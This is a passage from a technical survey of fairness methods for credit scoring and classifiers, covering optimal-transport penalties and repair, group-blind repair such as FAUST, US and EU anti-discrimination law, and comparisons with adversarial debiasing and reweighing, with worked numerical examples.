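All the penalties so far compare scores without accounting for whose they are. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, measure unfairness by how far score would have to move between people. Each person's score is like a pile of sand at the point given by their features. Moving sand from one person to another takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between their features. The penalty is the least total work needed to make the piles satisfy the fairness criterion.

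In the example with eight applicants, group A's scores add up to 2.0 and group B's to 1.2, so equalizing the averages requires moving 0.4 from A to B. If an applicant in A with a score of 0.6 is at a distance of 0.5 from someone in B, all 0.4 can move between them, for a transport cost of 0.2. If the closest pair across the two groups is 2 apart, the transport cost is at least 0.8. A penalty based only on scores would be the same in both cases.

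When training raises the score of a member of the favored group, A, it can easily raise the score of a close counterpart in B as well. It can't do this if the member has no counterpart. The penalty therefore pushes high scores down most strongly in regions of the feature space that only A occupies.

The method handles any criterion that is linear in the scores. One example is equal average scores across groups, a weaker condition than strong demographic parity. Another is a version of equalized odds that requires equal group averages both among people who repay and among people who default, which is linear because the outcomes are fixed data. For a continuous sensitive attribute such as age, the criterion is zero covariance between age and score. But the covariance can be zero even when scores depend strongly on age, for example if the youngest and oldest applicants both get high scores.

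The minimum cost isn't differentiable, so Buyl and De Bie smooth it by adding the same entropy term that makes Sinkhorn's algorithm fast. The smoothed cost is no longer zero for fair scores, so they subtract the smoothed cost of a relaxed problem in which the new scores may be as unfair as the old ones. A smoothing strength of 0.001 worked, but 0.1 drove scores towards 0 and 1 without making them look fair, and at 10 the penalty had no effect. Computing the cost takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, so they compute it within batches.

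For logistic regression, Buyl and De Bie compared their method with a simple penalty on the difference in average scores and with the barycenter penalty of Jiang and colleagues. For parity, all three gave similar trade-offs on four datasets, so taking features into account brought no visible benefit. For equalized odds, which the barycenter code didn't support, their method beat the simple penalty on the Adult data and on hospital data about diabetes, but not on Dutch census data. They suggest that people with the same outcome tend to have similar features, which makes exchanges between similar people easier to find.

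### Neural networks and language models

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) apply a Wasserstein penalty to text classifiers in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. A frozen pretrained language model turns each text into a vector, and a small network predicts the label from that vector. A second small network, trained beforehand, predicts the writer's or subject's group. The penalty is the $W_1$ distance between two distributions of pairs. In one, each pair holds the two networks' internal representations of the same text. In the other, the representations come from different texts, paired at random. The distance is zero only if the two representations are independent.

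Sorting doesn't work on long lists of numbers, so a third network, the critic, estimates the distance. It relies on a theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\max_f\ \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu f-\mathbb{E}_\nu f\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The critic learns an $f$ that separates real pairs from random ones as far as possible. Training alternates between improving the critic and updating the classifier to reduce the critic's estimate.

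The gap in the next table is the root-mean-square, over the classes, of the difference between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points. It measures whether people with the same true label are treated equally, not demographic parity. The groups are two dialects of American English for the tweets, and men and women for the biographies.

| Task | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: penalty | Gap: no penalty | Gap: penalty |
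|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 72.3% | 75.2% | 38.8 | 8.6 |
| Occupation from biography, BERT | 82.3% | 82.4% | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Occupation from biography, Mistral-based model | 85.5% | 85.2% | 13.9 | 10.0 |

Accuracy on the tweets rose, probably because dialect is, by design, more strongly linked to sentiment in the training tweets than in the test tweets. A model that relies less on dialect therefore makes fewer mistakes.

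The penalty removed little information about group membership from the network's representations. With BERT, another classifier could still recover a person's gender from them 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent without the penalty. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered this to 78 percent, but also reduced accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly widened the gap in true positive rates.

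On the tweets, the results depended heavily on design choices. Applying the penalty to the network's output instead of its last hidden layer left a gap of 29.8 points. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the rule for choosing the final model, which combined accuracy and fairness, selected one from the start of training, when the classifier was still performing near chance. That model had 50.4 percent accuracy and almost no gap.

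A penalty can also reduce the distance it targets without making decisions fairer. FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It penalizes an entropy-smoothed transport distance between each group's matching scores and everyone's. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of glaucoma detection on eye scans from a dataset of 10,000 samples.

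With race as the sensitive attribute, the penalty cut the distance by more than 96 percent for every racial group, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Yet the demographic parity gap rose from 8.8 to 11.8 points, and AUC fell from 70.1 to 66.3 percent. The gaps varied by about 6 points between runs, so the increase could be chance, but the improvement that Luo and colleagues had reported did not appear. Bakker and colleagues found that the original code differed from the published formulas and chose its final model on the test data. A corrected version didn't consistently help either.

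One likely reason is that the penalty acts on a different score from the one used for diagnosis. The training score measures how well each scan matches the patient's own clinical notes, and the penalty equalizes its distribution across groups. The diagnosis depends on whether the scan better matches "a photo of glaucoma" or "a photo of non-glaucoma", and the results of that comparison can still differ between groups after the training score has been equalized.

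## Repair when group membership cannot be used at prediction time

Score repair applies a different map to each group's scores, so a lender needs to know every applicant's group to use it. Lenders often lack this information. US creditors generally may not ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with the main exception being to test compliance with fair lending rules. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, quote this rule and add that France doesn't record race or ethnicity even in its census. A bank can ask customers to volunteer the information, but few may answer, and response rates may differ between groups.

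A lender may also have group labels for a test sample but no legal right to use them when it decides on an application.

### United States law

US discrimination law covers both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact. Under the disparate impact doctrine, which comes from *Griggs*, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Using group-specific maps reduces disparate impact but may itself count as disparate treatment.

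The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted the four-fifths rule as a guideline for disparate impact in 1978. Trying to avoid disparate impact can also make an employer liable, as it did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given its firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the open positions. The city discarded the results, citing the risk of a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that every group has a fair chance.

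Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers both group-specific maps, which adjust scores, and the equivalent group-specific thresholds.

Federal policy has turned against disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. Credit regulations had recognized disparate impact since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing this "effects test" and stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the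 CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The same rule narrows special purpose credit programs, one of the few ways lenders could openly take group membership into account. These programs serve people who might otherwise not get credit, and creditors may no longer require participants to share a race, color, national origin or sex.

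Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026, and notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the act. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' side, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such suit.

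An executive order or agency rule cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. But US lenders now have less reason to fear federal regulators over unequal approval rates, and they still may not treat applicants differently by race or sex. A lender that wants parity anyway therefore has good reason to look for a method that doesn't use an applicant's group at prediction time.

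### European Union law

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The EU's Court of Justice also limits corrections. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that allowed for each candidate's circumstances. In *Test-Achats* (2011) it ruled that sex may not determine insurance prices. Zehlike and colleagues suggest full repair of risk scores as a way to comply with that ruling. This could defeat the purpose, since a man and a woman with the same raw risk score would then pay different premiums solely because the repair maps for men and women differ.

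Developers also need legal permission to hold the data. EU data protection law restricts the processing of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. They may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions are much easier to meet when a repair needs only a labelled sample at the design stage than when it needs every new applicant's ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that deploy them.

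### The case for adjustable repair

Zehlike and colleagues argue that group-specific repair can satisfy both US and EU law if the amount of repair is adjustable. Neither legal system sets a fixed numerical limit, although scholars often assume that a court will find discrimination below the four-fifths threshold in the US, or below 75 percent in the EU. Moving closer to parity makes such a finding less likely, and a smaller gap is easier to justify if a court does find discrimination. An organization can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up to lower its legal risk.

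Developers have more freedom to correct for group differences while designing a selection procedure than after candidates have been scored. Zehlike and colleagues accept that fixed quotas at the later stage would fail in both legal systems. They argue that their repair isn't a quota, because the number selected from each group still depends on the raw scores. They also argue that it is lawful if a human makes the final decision and can overrule the score. They would repair more where a decision shapes future opportunities, as in college admissions or large loans, and less where it mainly rewards past performance.

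The distinction from a quota is plausible for partial repair but weak for full repair. In its proponents' example, a college admits the top half of its applicants, and full repair selects exactly half of each group. The part of the argument about American law is also outdated, because it relies on *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), which allowed colleges to consider race within a broader review of each applicant. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court effectively ended that practice, so human review would no longer make a race-specific map lawful in college admissions.

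### Why guessing the group fails

Generali Lince and colleagues show by example that guessing each applicant's group from the features and applying that group's map generally doesn't produce parity. Suppose two groups are equally large, with group A's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's from 0.5 to 1. Anyone who scores below 0.5 must belong to A. Anyone above 0.5 is twice as likely to belong to B as to A, so the best guess there is B.

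With the true labels, full repair spreads both groups evenly from 0.25 to 1, and a threshold of 0.625 approves half of each. With the guessed labels, everyone in the upper half of A goes through B's map, which lowers their scores instead of raising them. At the same threshold, the lender approves 25 percent of A and 50 percent of B. A threshold of 0.75 on the unrepaired scores would have approved the same people.

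The guesses are wrong only for members of A who look like members of B, and in this example those are A's best applicants. The mistakes are therefore related to the scores, so they don't average out. Equalizing the scores of the two guessed groups can fail for the same reason. In a second example, it leaves the true groups with approval rates of 60 and 40 percent at one threshold.

### The best predictor without the label

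Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the most accurate predictor that satisfies strong demographic parity without receiving the label. Their result covers two groups and squared error. The predictor needs only two numbers about a person with features $x$. One is the ordinary prediction, $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. The other measures how strongly the features indicate each group:

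$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(A\mid x)}{p_A}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. It is positive for features that are more common in A, negative for features that are more common in B, and zero for features that are equally common in both.

Suppose a lender knows only its applicants' occupations, and the two groups are equally large.

| Occupation | Share of A | Share of B | $\Delta$ | Ordinary score | Repaired score |
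|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Teacher | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Nurse | 20% | 50% | −0.86 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

People with the same features get the same score, so the groups' score distributions can differ only where some features are more common in one group than in the other. Group A has a surplus of engineers equal to 30 percent of the group, and B has an equally large surplus of nurses. The two distributions will differ unless the surplus engineers and surplus nurses get the same score. The lender can't tell which engineers and nurses are surplus, so it has to give all of them that score. The common score with the least squared change is the average of the engineers' and nurses' original scores, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. That average is 0.625, and 60 percent of each group receives it.

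With many kinds of people, the lender also has to decide whom to match with whom. When $\Delta$ is close to zero, the surplus is a small part of the people with those features, so moving it means moving many others as well. The cost of sending a unit of surplus from $\eta$ to a new score $y$ is therefore

$$\frac{(\eta-y)^2}{|\Delta|}.$$

Each starting point has two coordinates, $\eta$ and $\Delta$, and each destination has one, so this is a transport problem from two dimensions to one. The solution is a barycenter of the two surpluses under this cost. If it pairs someone at $(\eta_1,\Delta_1)$ with someone at $(\eta_2,\Delta_2)$, both get the score

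$$\frac{|\Delta_2|\,\eta_1+|\Delta_1|\,\eta_2}{|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|}.$$

Scores move further for people whose features strongly indicate their group than for people with ambiguous features, and people with $\Delta=0$ keep their ordinary scores. If the features reveal the group with certainty, the formula becomes $p_A\eta_1+p_B\eta_2$, the same average as in group-specific repair. In general, the pairing has no explicit formula and must be computed numerically. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best predictor exists and is unique if the pairs $(\eta,\Delta)$ are spread out enough that they don't concentrate on a curve.

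### What the missing label costs

Without the label, the repair no longer preserves the order within each group. In the example, nurses overtake teachers in both groups. Engineers in group B drop from 0.80 to 0.625, although B is the lower-scoring group. Divol and Gaucher prove that some loss of order is unavoidable when the ordinary predictions violate parity and no features identify a group with certainty. Every predictor that achieves parity without the label then ties or reverses some pairs of people in the same group whom the ordinary predictions score differently.

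Accuracy also falls. The repair in the table has a mean squared change of 0.0131. If repayment depends only on occupation, a lender that knew the groups could reach parity by breaking ties at random, with a mean squared change of 0.0038, less than a third as much.

Without the group label, the score changes needed for exact parity don't shrink with the disparity. Suppose engineers made up 25.5 percent of A and 24.5 percent of B, and nurses made up 34.5 percent of A and 35.5 percent of B. The largest approval gap would be only one percentage point, but exact parity would still require all engineers and nurses to have the same score, so the mean squared change would still be 0.0131. If the label were available, it would be about 0.0001. Generali Lince and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations, where full repair pulled nearly everyone's prediction towards the overall average when the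 features barely indicated the group. A lender with a small gap should therefore consider partial repair.

When repair can use group membership, one repaired score gives the best class decisions under parity, however the two kinds of error are weighted. Without group membership, this is true only if the best decisions are nested, meaning that an applicant rejected at one required probability of repayment is never approved at a higher one. Divol and Gaucher show that nesting can fail, and that the repaired score then gives suboptimal decisions for at least one threshold.

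### The FAUST algorithm

Generali Lince and colleagues turned this theory into an algorithm called FAUST, short for "Fairness for Aware and Unaware SeTtings". It needs group labels to build the repair but not to apply it.

1. Train an ordinary model for $\eta$ and a classifier that estimates the probability of each group from the features.
2. Compute $\eta$ and $\Delta$ for a sample of people. Put those with positive $\Delta$ on one side and those with negative $\Delta$ on the other, and weight each person by $|\Delta|$.
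3. Find the optimal coupling between the two sides. For full parity, the cost of a pair is $(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2/(|\Delta_1|+|\Delta_2|)$. Wasserstein and total variation penalties lead to other costs and a partial repair.
4. Give each person the average of the common scores from all their pairs.
5. Train a random forest to predict these repaired scores from $\eta$ and $\Delta$. For a new applicant, compute the two numbers and feed them to the forest.

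The transport problem involves only these two numbers, however many features the data have, so FAUST doesn't need the huge samples that joint repair of many features requires. The whole procedure took about 15 seconds for 10,000 people. For samples above about 30,000, the team recommends averaging the results of many small batches.

The team tested FAUST on two datasets. One covers 20,649 law students, with first-year grades as the target and white and non-white students as the groups. The other is the crime data, where the groups are communities with and without a white majority. The base model was a linear regression. The table compares full repair with the unrepaired model, averaged over ten random splits. The gap is the largest difference in approval rates between the groups at any threshold.

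| Method | Law: error | Law: $W_2$ left | Law: gap left | Crime: error | Crime: $W_2$ left | Crime: gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST without label | 105% | 11% | 14% | 190% | 9% | 18% |
| FAUST with label | 103% | 11% | 13% | 164% | 13% | 17% |
| Guessed label | 103% | 37% | 44% | 171% | 23% | 27% |
| Maps averaged by group probability | 102% | 46% | 56% | 149% | 27% | 36% |
| FairReg | 106% | 41% | 13% | 200% | 17% | 16% |
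| FRAPPÉ | 152% | 68% | 17% | 237% | 35% | 49% |

FairReg and FRAPPÉ are earlier methods that also work without the group label at prediction time. FairReg assigns scores from a fixed grid, partly at random, and FRAPPÉ trains a small neural network to add a correction to each score.

FAUST removed about as much disparity without the group label as with it. Repair using a guessed label left almost half of the largest gap on the law data. On census data with men and women as the groups and age as the outcome, it left 88 percent of the gap, while FAUST left 17 percent. FairReg equalized approval rates about as well as FAUST but left larger $W_2$ distances.

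The 5 percent increase in error on the law data looks small mainly because grades are hard to predict. Predicting the same grade for every student gives a squared error of 0.0101, and the unrepaired model's error rounds to 0.009. By these figures, FAUST removed between a quarter and four-fifths of the model's advantage over that constant prediction. On the crime data, it removed about 60 percent.

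FAUST's weakest point is probably the group classifier. Adding random noise to the estimated group probabilities made the groups seem more alike than they were, so FAUST repaired too little and the disparity grew. Noise in the ordinary predictions raised the error but barely affected parity. The team has not proved a bound on the remaining gap for a finite sample.

### Noisy labels and proxies

A lender sometimes has an imperfect proxy for the group, such as an estimate of race from surname and address. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that FAUST can treat this proxy as another feature when computing $\Delta$. The repair stays the same if the proxy adds no information and becomes group-specific if the proxy is perfect.

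This requires some people with true group labels, because the classifier has to learn how reliable the proxy is. If a lender has only noisy labels, the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Suppose the groups are equally large and 20 percent of the labels are wrong, with errors unrelated to people's features. Each labelled group is then four-fifths one true group and one-fifth the other. For a model that uses only the features, every approval gap between the labelled groups is 60 percent of the true gap, so closing the gap between the labelled groups also closes the true one. This doesn't hold for labels guessed from the features, because their errors depend on the same features as the scores.

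### One map for everyone

Zhou and Mareček do not use individuals' group labels even to construct the repair. Their method uses each group's distribution of features in the wider population, which might come from a census, and applies a single map to everyone.

A single map that keeps everyone in strict order can't equalize two different distributions. If 40 percent of one group and 70 percent of another fall below some value, the same shares will fall below wherever the map sends that value. The map has to merge different people or split similar ones. If $K(y\mid x)$ is the share of people with feature value $x$ whom the map sends to $y$, parity requires

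$$\sum_x K(y\mid x)\,\big[P(x\mid A)-P(x\mid B)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } y.$$

This condition involves only the two group distributions. In the example with three occupations, the lender could compute the repaired scores from the ordinary scores and the shares in the table, without knowing any applicant's group.

Repair can also move scores onto a target distribution other than a barycenter. In an example from Zhou and Mareček, a school that has changed its entrance exam can keep its old cutoff by moving the new scores onto the old distribution. The same approach suits a developer who trained a model on old data and can't retrain it.

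The method assumes that the people in the data are a representative sample of the population, but loan applicants often aren't. If the applicants from A were 50 percent engineers, 40 percent teachers and 10 percent nurses, and those from B were 10, 30 and 60 percent, the scores in the table would leave a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups at a threshold of 0.61, and a lender without any labels wouldn't notice it.

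### Whether the model still uses the group

Divol and Gaucher describe their own optimum as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment" because it relies on an estimate of the sensitive attribute. One counterargument is that the model never receives the attribute itself, so two people with identical features get the same score. A nurse, for example, gets 0.625 in either group, whereas a group-specific map can give nurses in different groups different scores.

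This reply is correct but covers only people with identical features. Suppose the lender also knows whether applicants visit pinterest.com, which helps predict their sex but not whether they will repay. This information changes $\Delta$ but not $\eta$, so the model can use it to give different scores to two engineers with the same chance of repaying, because one of them seems more likely to be a woman.

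Methods that never compute $\Delta$ face the same difficulty, because the theorem about order covers every predictor that achieves parity without the group label, including one trained with a Wasserstein penalty and no group input. Such a model can still learn to reward features that indicate one group, but this is harder to see.

Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs may help in court, but the developer's purpose could also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven's promotion exam didn't use race as an input either, but the Supreme Court objected to the city's reason for discarding the results. A lender that tunes a model to equalize approval rates by race might face a similar objection. Its best answer would be that it tuned the model before anyone applied, which is closer to the test design that *Ricci* permits than to discarding results people have already earned.

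## How transport compares with adversarial training and reweighting

Developers can pursue demographic parity without computing any transport distance. Adversarial training, a popular alternative, trains a second model to predict people's groups from the first model's scores, and penalizes the first model when the predictions are correct. Reweighing gives some training examples more weight than others. AIF360, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, includes both methods.

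### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes the standard version of the first approach, adversarial debiasing. A predictor turns a person's features into a score, and an adversary uses only that score to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. Let $L_P$ be the predictor's loss and $L_A$ the adversary's. Each training step goes as follows.

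1. The predictor scores a batch of people.
2. The adversary guesses their groups, and its parameters take a small step that lowers $L_A$.
3. The predictor's parameters take a small step meant to lower $L_P$ while raising $L_A$.

In the third step, let $g_P$ and $g_A$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the predictor's parameters. The parameters move in the direction opposite to

$$g_P-\operatorname{proj}_{g_A}g_P-\alpha\,g_A,$$

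where $\operatorname{proj}_{g_A}g_P$ is the part of $g_P$ that lies along $g_A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The last term pushes the adversary's loss up. The middle term is needed because a step that improves the predictions may lower the adversary's loss by more than the last term raises it. Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with $g_P=(2,1)$, $g_A=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=0.25$. Without the middle term, the parameters move in the direction $(-1.75,-1)$, which lowers the adversary's loss. With the middle term, they move in the direction $(0.25,-1)$, which raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the predictor's.

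Zhang and colleagues first tried adversarial training on simulated data. Each person belongs to group $r=0$ or $r=1$ with equal probability and has a hidden quality that follows a bell curve centered at $r$. The model's inputs are $r$ and a noisy measurement $u$ of the quality. A second noisy measurement, which is not an input, determines the outcome. Ordinary logistic regression gives the score $\sigma(0.7u+0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adversarial training changes the score to about $\sigma(0.6u-0.6r+0.6)$. The difference $u-r$ has the same distribution in both groups, so these scores do too.

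Transport gives nearly the same scores as adversarial training in this example. Applying full repair by hand to the true probabilities gives every person a score that differs from the adversarially trained one by less than 0.02.

### What a perfect adversary measures

Suppose the adversary's loss is log loss, so that giving the true group a probability $q$ costs $-\log q$. The best possible estimate for someone with score $r$ is the actual share of each group among people with that score. Let $\mu_a$ be the score distribution in group $a$, $p_a$ the group's share of the population, and $\bar\mu=\sum_a p_a\mu_a$ the distribution of everyone's scores. The best estimate for group $a$ is then $p_a\mu_a(r)/\bar\mu(r)$, and its average loss is

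$$-\sum_a p_a\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mu_a}\log\frac{p_a\,\mu_a(r)}{\bar\mu(r)}=H(A)-\sum_a p_a\,KL(\mu_a\,\|\,\bar\mu).$$

Here $H(A)=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$ is the loss of an adversary that uses only the group sizes. $KL(\mu_a\|\bar\mu)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\mu_a/\bar\mu)$ over group $a$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

The last sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups, weighted by their sizes. Raising a perfect adversary's loss therefore means lowering this divergence. When the loss reaches $H(A)$, the divergence is zero and all groups have the same score distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the scores are then independent of the group.

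Like total variation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on which scores the groups share and not on how far apart the other scores are. In the example with eight applicants, half of each group has a score that also occurs in the other group. A perfect adversary has only a 50% chance of guessing these people's group correctly, but it identifies everyone else's with certainty. The divergence is therefore 0.5 bits out of a possible 1. Half geometric repair halves $W_1$, but it leaves the groups with no scores in common, so the divergence rises to 1 bit.

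This can leave the predictor without a useful gradient. If everyone in one group scores 0.3 and everyone in the other 0.7, moving them to 0.45 and 0.55 doesn't lower the divergence, while $W_1$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In practice, adversaries are imperfect and their guesses change smoothly with the score, so they still usually provide some gradient.

A Wasserstein critic, like the one Leteno and colleagues used for text, avoids the problem because it estimates $W_1$ instead of guessing the group.

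### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The guarantee requires the best possible adversary. If a weaker one fails, that rules out only the differences it can detect. Zhang and colleagues note that when a linear regression adversary fails, it shows only that the predictions have no linear relationship with the group.

In the earlier example, two groups have the same average score. The first has four people at 0.4 and one person at 0.9, and everyone in the second is at 0.5. An adversary that uses logistic regression to guess the group from the score does best by ignoring the score, because its fitted slope is zero when the averages are equal. Yet a lender with a threshold of 0.45 approves 20 percent of the first group and 100 percent of the second.

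Even a perfect adversary's loss can be close to chance when a classifier treats two groups quite differently. Suppose a lender approves 57 percent of one group and 43 percent of another group of equal size. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The best adversary that sees only these decisions has a loss of 0.683 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. A developer watching the loss during training could easily mistake a difference of 0.01 for noise.

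A Wasserstein critic can also understate how much the scores depend on the sensitive attribute. Any critic whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of score gives a lower bound on $W_1$, so a small value may just mean that the critic is poorly trained. With either method, the developer should train a new classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished model's outputs, and also compute the approval gaps directly.

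### Unstable training

Zhang and colleagues prove that if training converges, the predictor's output doesn't help the adversary. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own parameters and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is rarely true of neural networks. It also doesn't show that training will converge. Each model's updates change the other's task, so the predictor can improve against the current adversary and then lose that advantage when the adversary is updated.

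They had these difficulties on the Adult census data, where they sought equalized odds between men and women. For this criterion the adversary also receives the true outcome, so training penalizes the predictor only for revealing more about the group than the outcome does. At first, training got stuck in poor solutions that were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing $\alpha$ in proportion to the square root of the number of steps helped, as long as the predictor's step size shrank at the same time. They call the method "often touchy" and warn that wrong settings quickly make it diverge.

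| | Women: no adversary | Women: adversary | Men: no adversary | Men: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted to have high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent, and the remaining differences in error rates between men and women were not statistically significant. The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that men were still almost twice as likely as women to get a positive prediction, so equalized odds left a large parity gap. The figures come from one model trained with the adversary and one without, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

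### Hiding the group in a learned representation

An adversary can also take a network's hidden layer as input instead of its final score. The goal is then the same as in feature repair, but the network learns the new features itself.

This makes adversaries attractive for images and text, where estimating a joint transport map for hundreds of numbers would require enormous samples. But a long list of numbers can reveal the group in many more ways than a single score can, so a weak adversary is more likely to miss some of them. For example, the penalty from Leteno and colleagues' Wasserstein critic left a person's gender easy to recover.

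### Reweighing

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published reweighing in 2012. It leaves the features and labels unchanged and gives everyone in group $a$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Suppose a lender has records for two groups of 50 people, with 30 positive outcomes in the first group and 10 in the second. Overall, 40 percent of outcomes are positive, so independence would mean 20 positive outcomes in each group.

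| Group and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, positive | 30 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Group 1, negative | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group 2, positive | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Group 2, negative | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Reweighting always makes the labels independent of the group, because multiplying $P(A=a,Y=y)$ by the weight gives $P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)$. It doesn't change the group sizes or the overall share of positive outcomes.

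Reweighting the training data does not guarantee that the predictions satisfy parity. If some feature reveals the outcome perfectly, the model learns the same rule with or without the weights, and it approves 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. If the features are useless, the weighted model gives everyone a score of 0.4, which satisfies parity.

Most data lie between these extremes. Suppose the only feature besides group is the result of a test. In both groups, three-quarters of people with positive outcomes pass it, and one-quarter of the others do. An ordinary model that uses the test result and the group gives people who pass a score of 0.82 in group 1 and 0.43 in group 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves the 55 percent of group 1 who pass and nobody from group 2.

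After reweighing, everyone who passes gets a score of 0.67 and everyone who fails gets 0.18, whatever their group. The lender then approves 55 percent of group 1 and 35 percent of group 2. A gap of 20 points remains, down from 55, because a larger share of group 1 passes the test. In this example reweighing achieves equalized odds, since the lender approves three-quarters of the people with positive outcomes in each group and one-quarter of those with negative outcomes.

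For a flexible model that knows the group, the weights multiply the odds of a positive outcome by $w(a,1)/w(a,0)$, which is 4/9 for everyone in group 1 and 8/3 for everyone in group 2. A threshold of 0.5 on the reweighted scores is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the ordinary scores of 0.69 in group 1 and 0.27 in group 2. Transport repair also amounts to group-specific thresholds, but it derives them from the score distributions, whereas reweighing uses only the outcome counts and so cannot ensure equal approval rates.

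Zhou and Mareček tested reweighing alongside their group-blind method. They trained random forests on the Adult data, with sex or race as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race. They withheld the attribute from the forests and averaged the results over ten splits. Reweighing made the training labels much more equal across groups but barely changed the predictions. Zhou and Mareček suggest that this is because the weights apply only to the training data. The underlying reason is probably that the features still predict the outcome in much the same way after reweighing, and their distributions still differ between the groups.

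Their results don't show whether transport is better than reweighing in general. In the same test, the barycenter method repaired only the two features whose distributions differed most between the groups, and a forest trained on the original data then used them to make predictions. The repair made those two features almost independent of the group, but its effect on predictions varied a lot between splits, and accuracy dropped noticeably on the Adult data. The rank-based repair of Feldman and colleagues left the Adult features unchanged, so the test doesn't show how well it works.

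### Requirements and guarantees

The table compares the basic version of each method.

| | Transport repair of scores | Adversarial debiasing | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Approval gaps shrink with sample size, for any model | Independence only if the adversary is the best possible and its loss reaches $H(A)$ | Training labels independent of the group, but not predictions |
| Access to the model | Scores only | Control of gradient-based training | A training algorithm that accepts weights |
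| Outcome labels | Not needed for the repair | Needed | Needed |
| Group at prediction | Needed, except in special versions | Optional | Optional |
| Settings to tune | Amount of repair | Penalty weight, adversary's design, step sizes | None |
| Extra computing | Sorting | A second model, and retraining for each penalty weight | Counting people in each cell |
| Images and text | Easy for single scores, hard for long representations | Suitable for both | Suitable for both |

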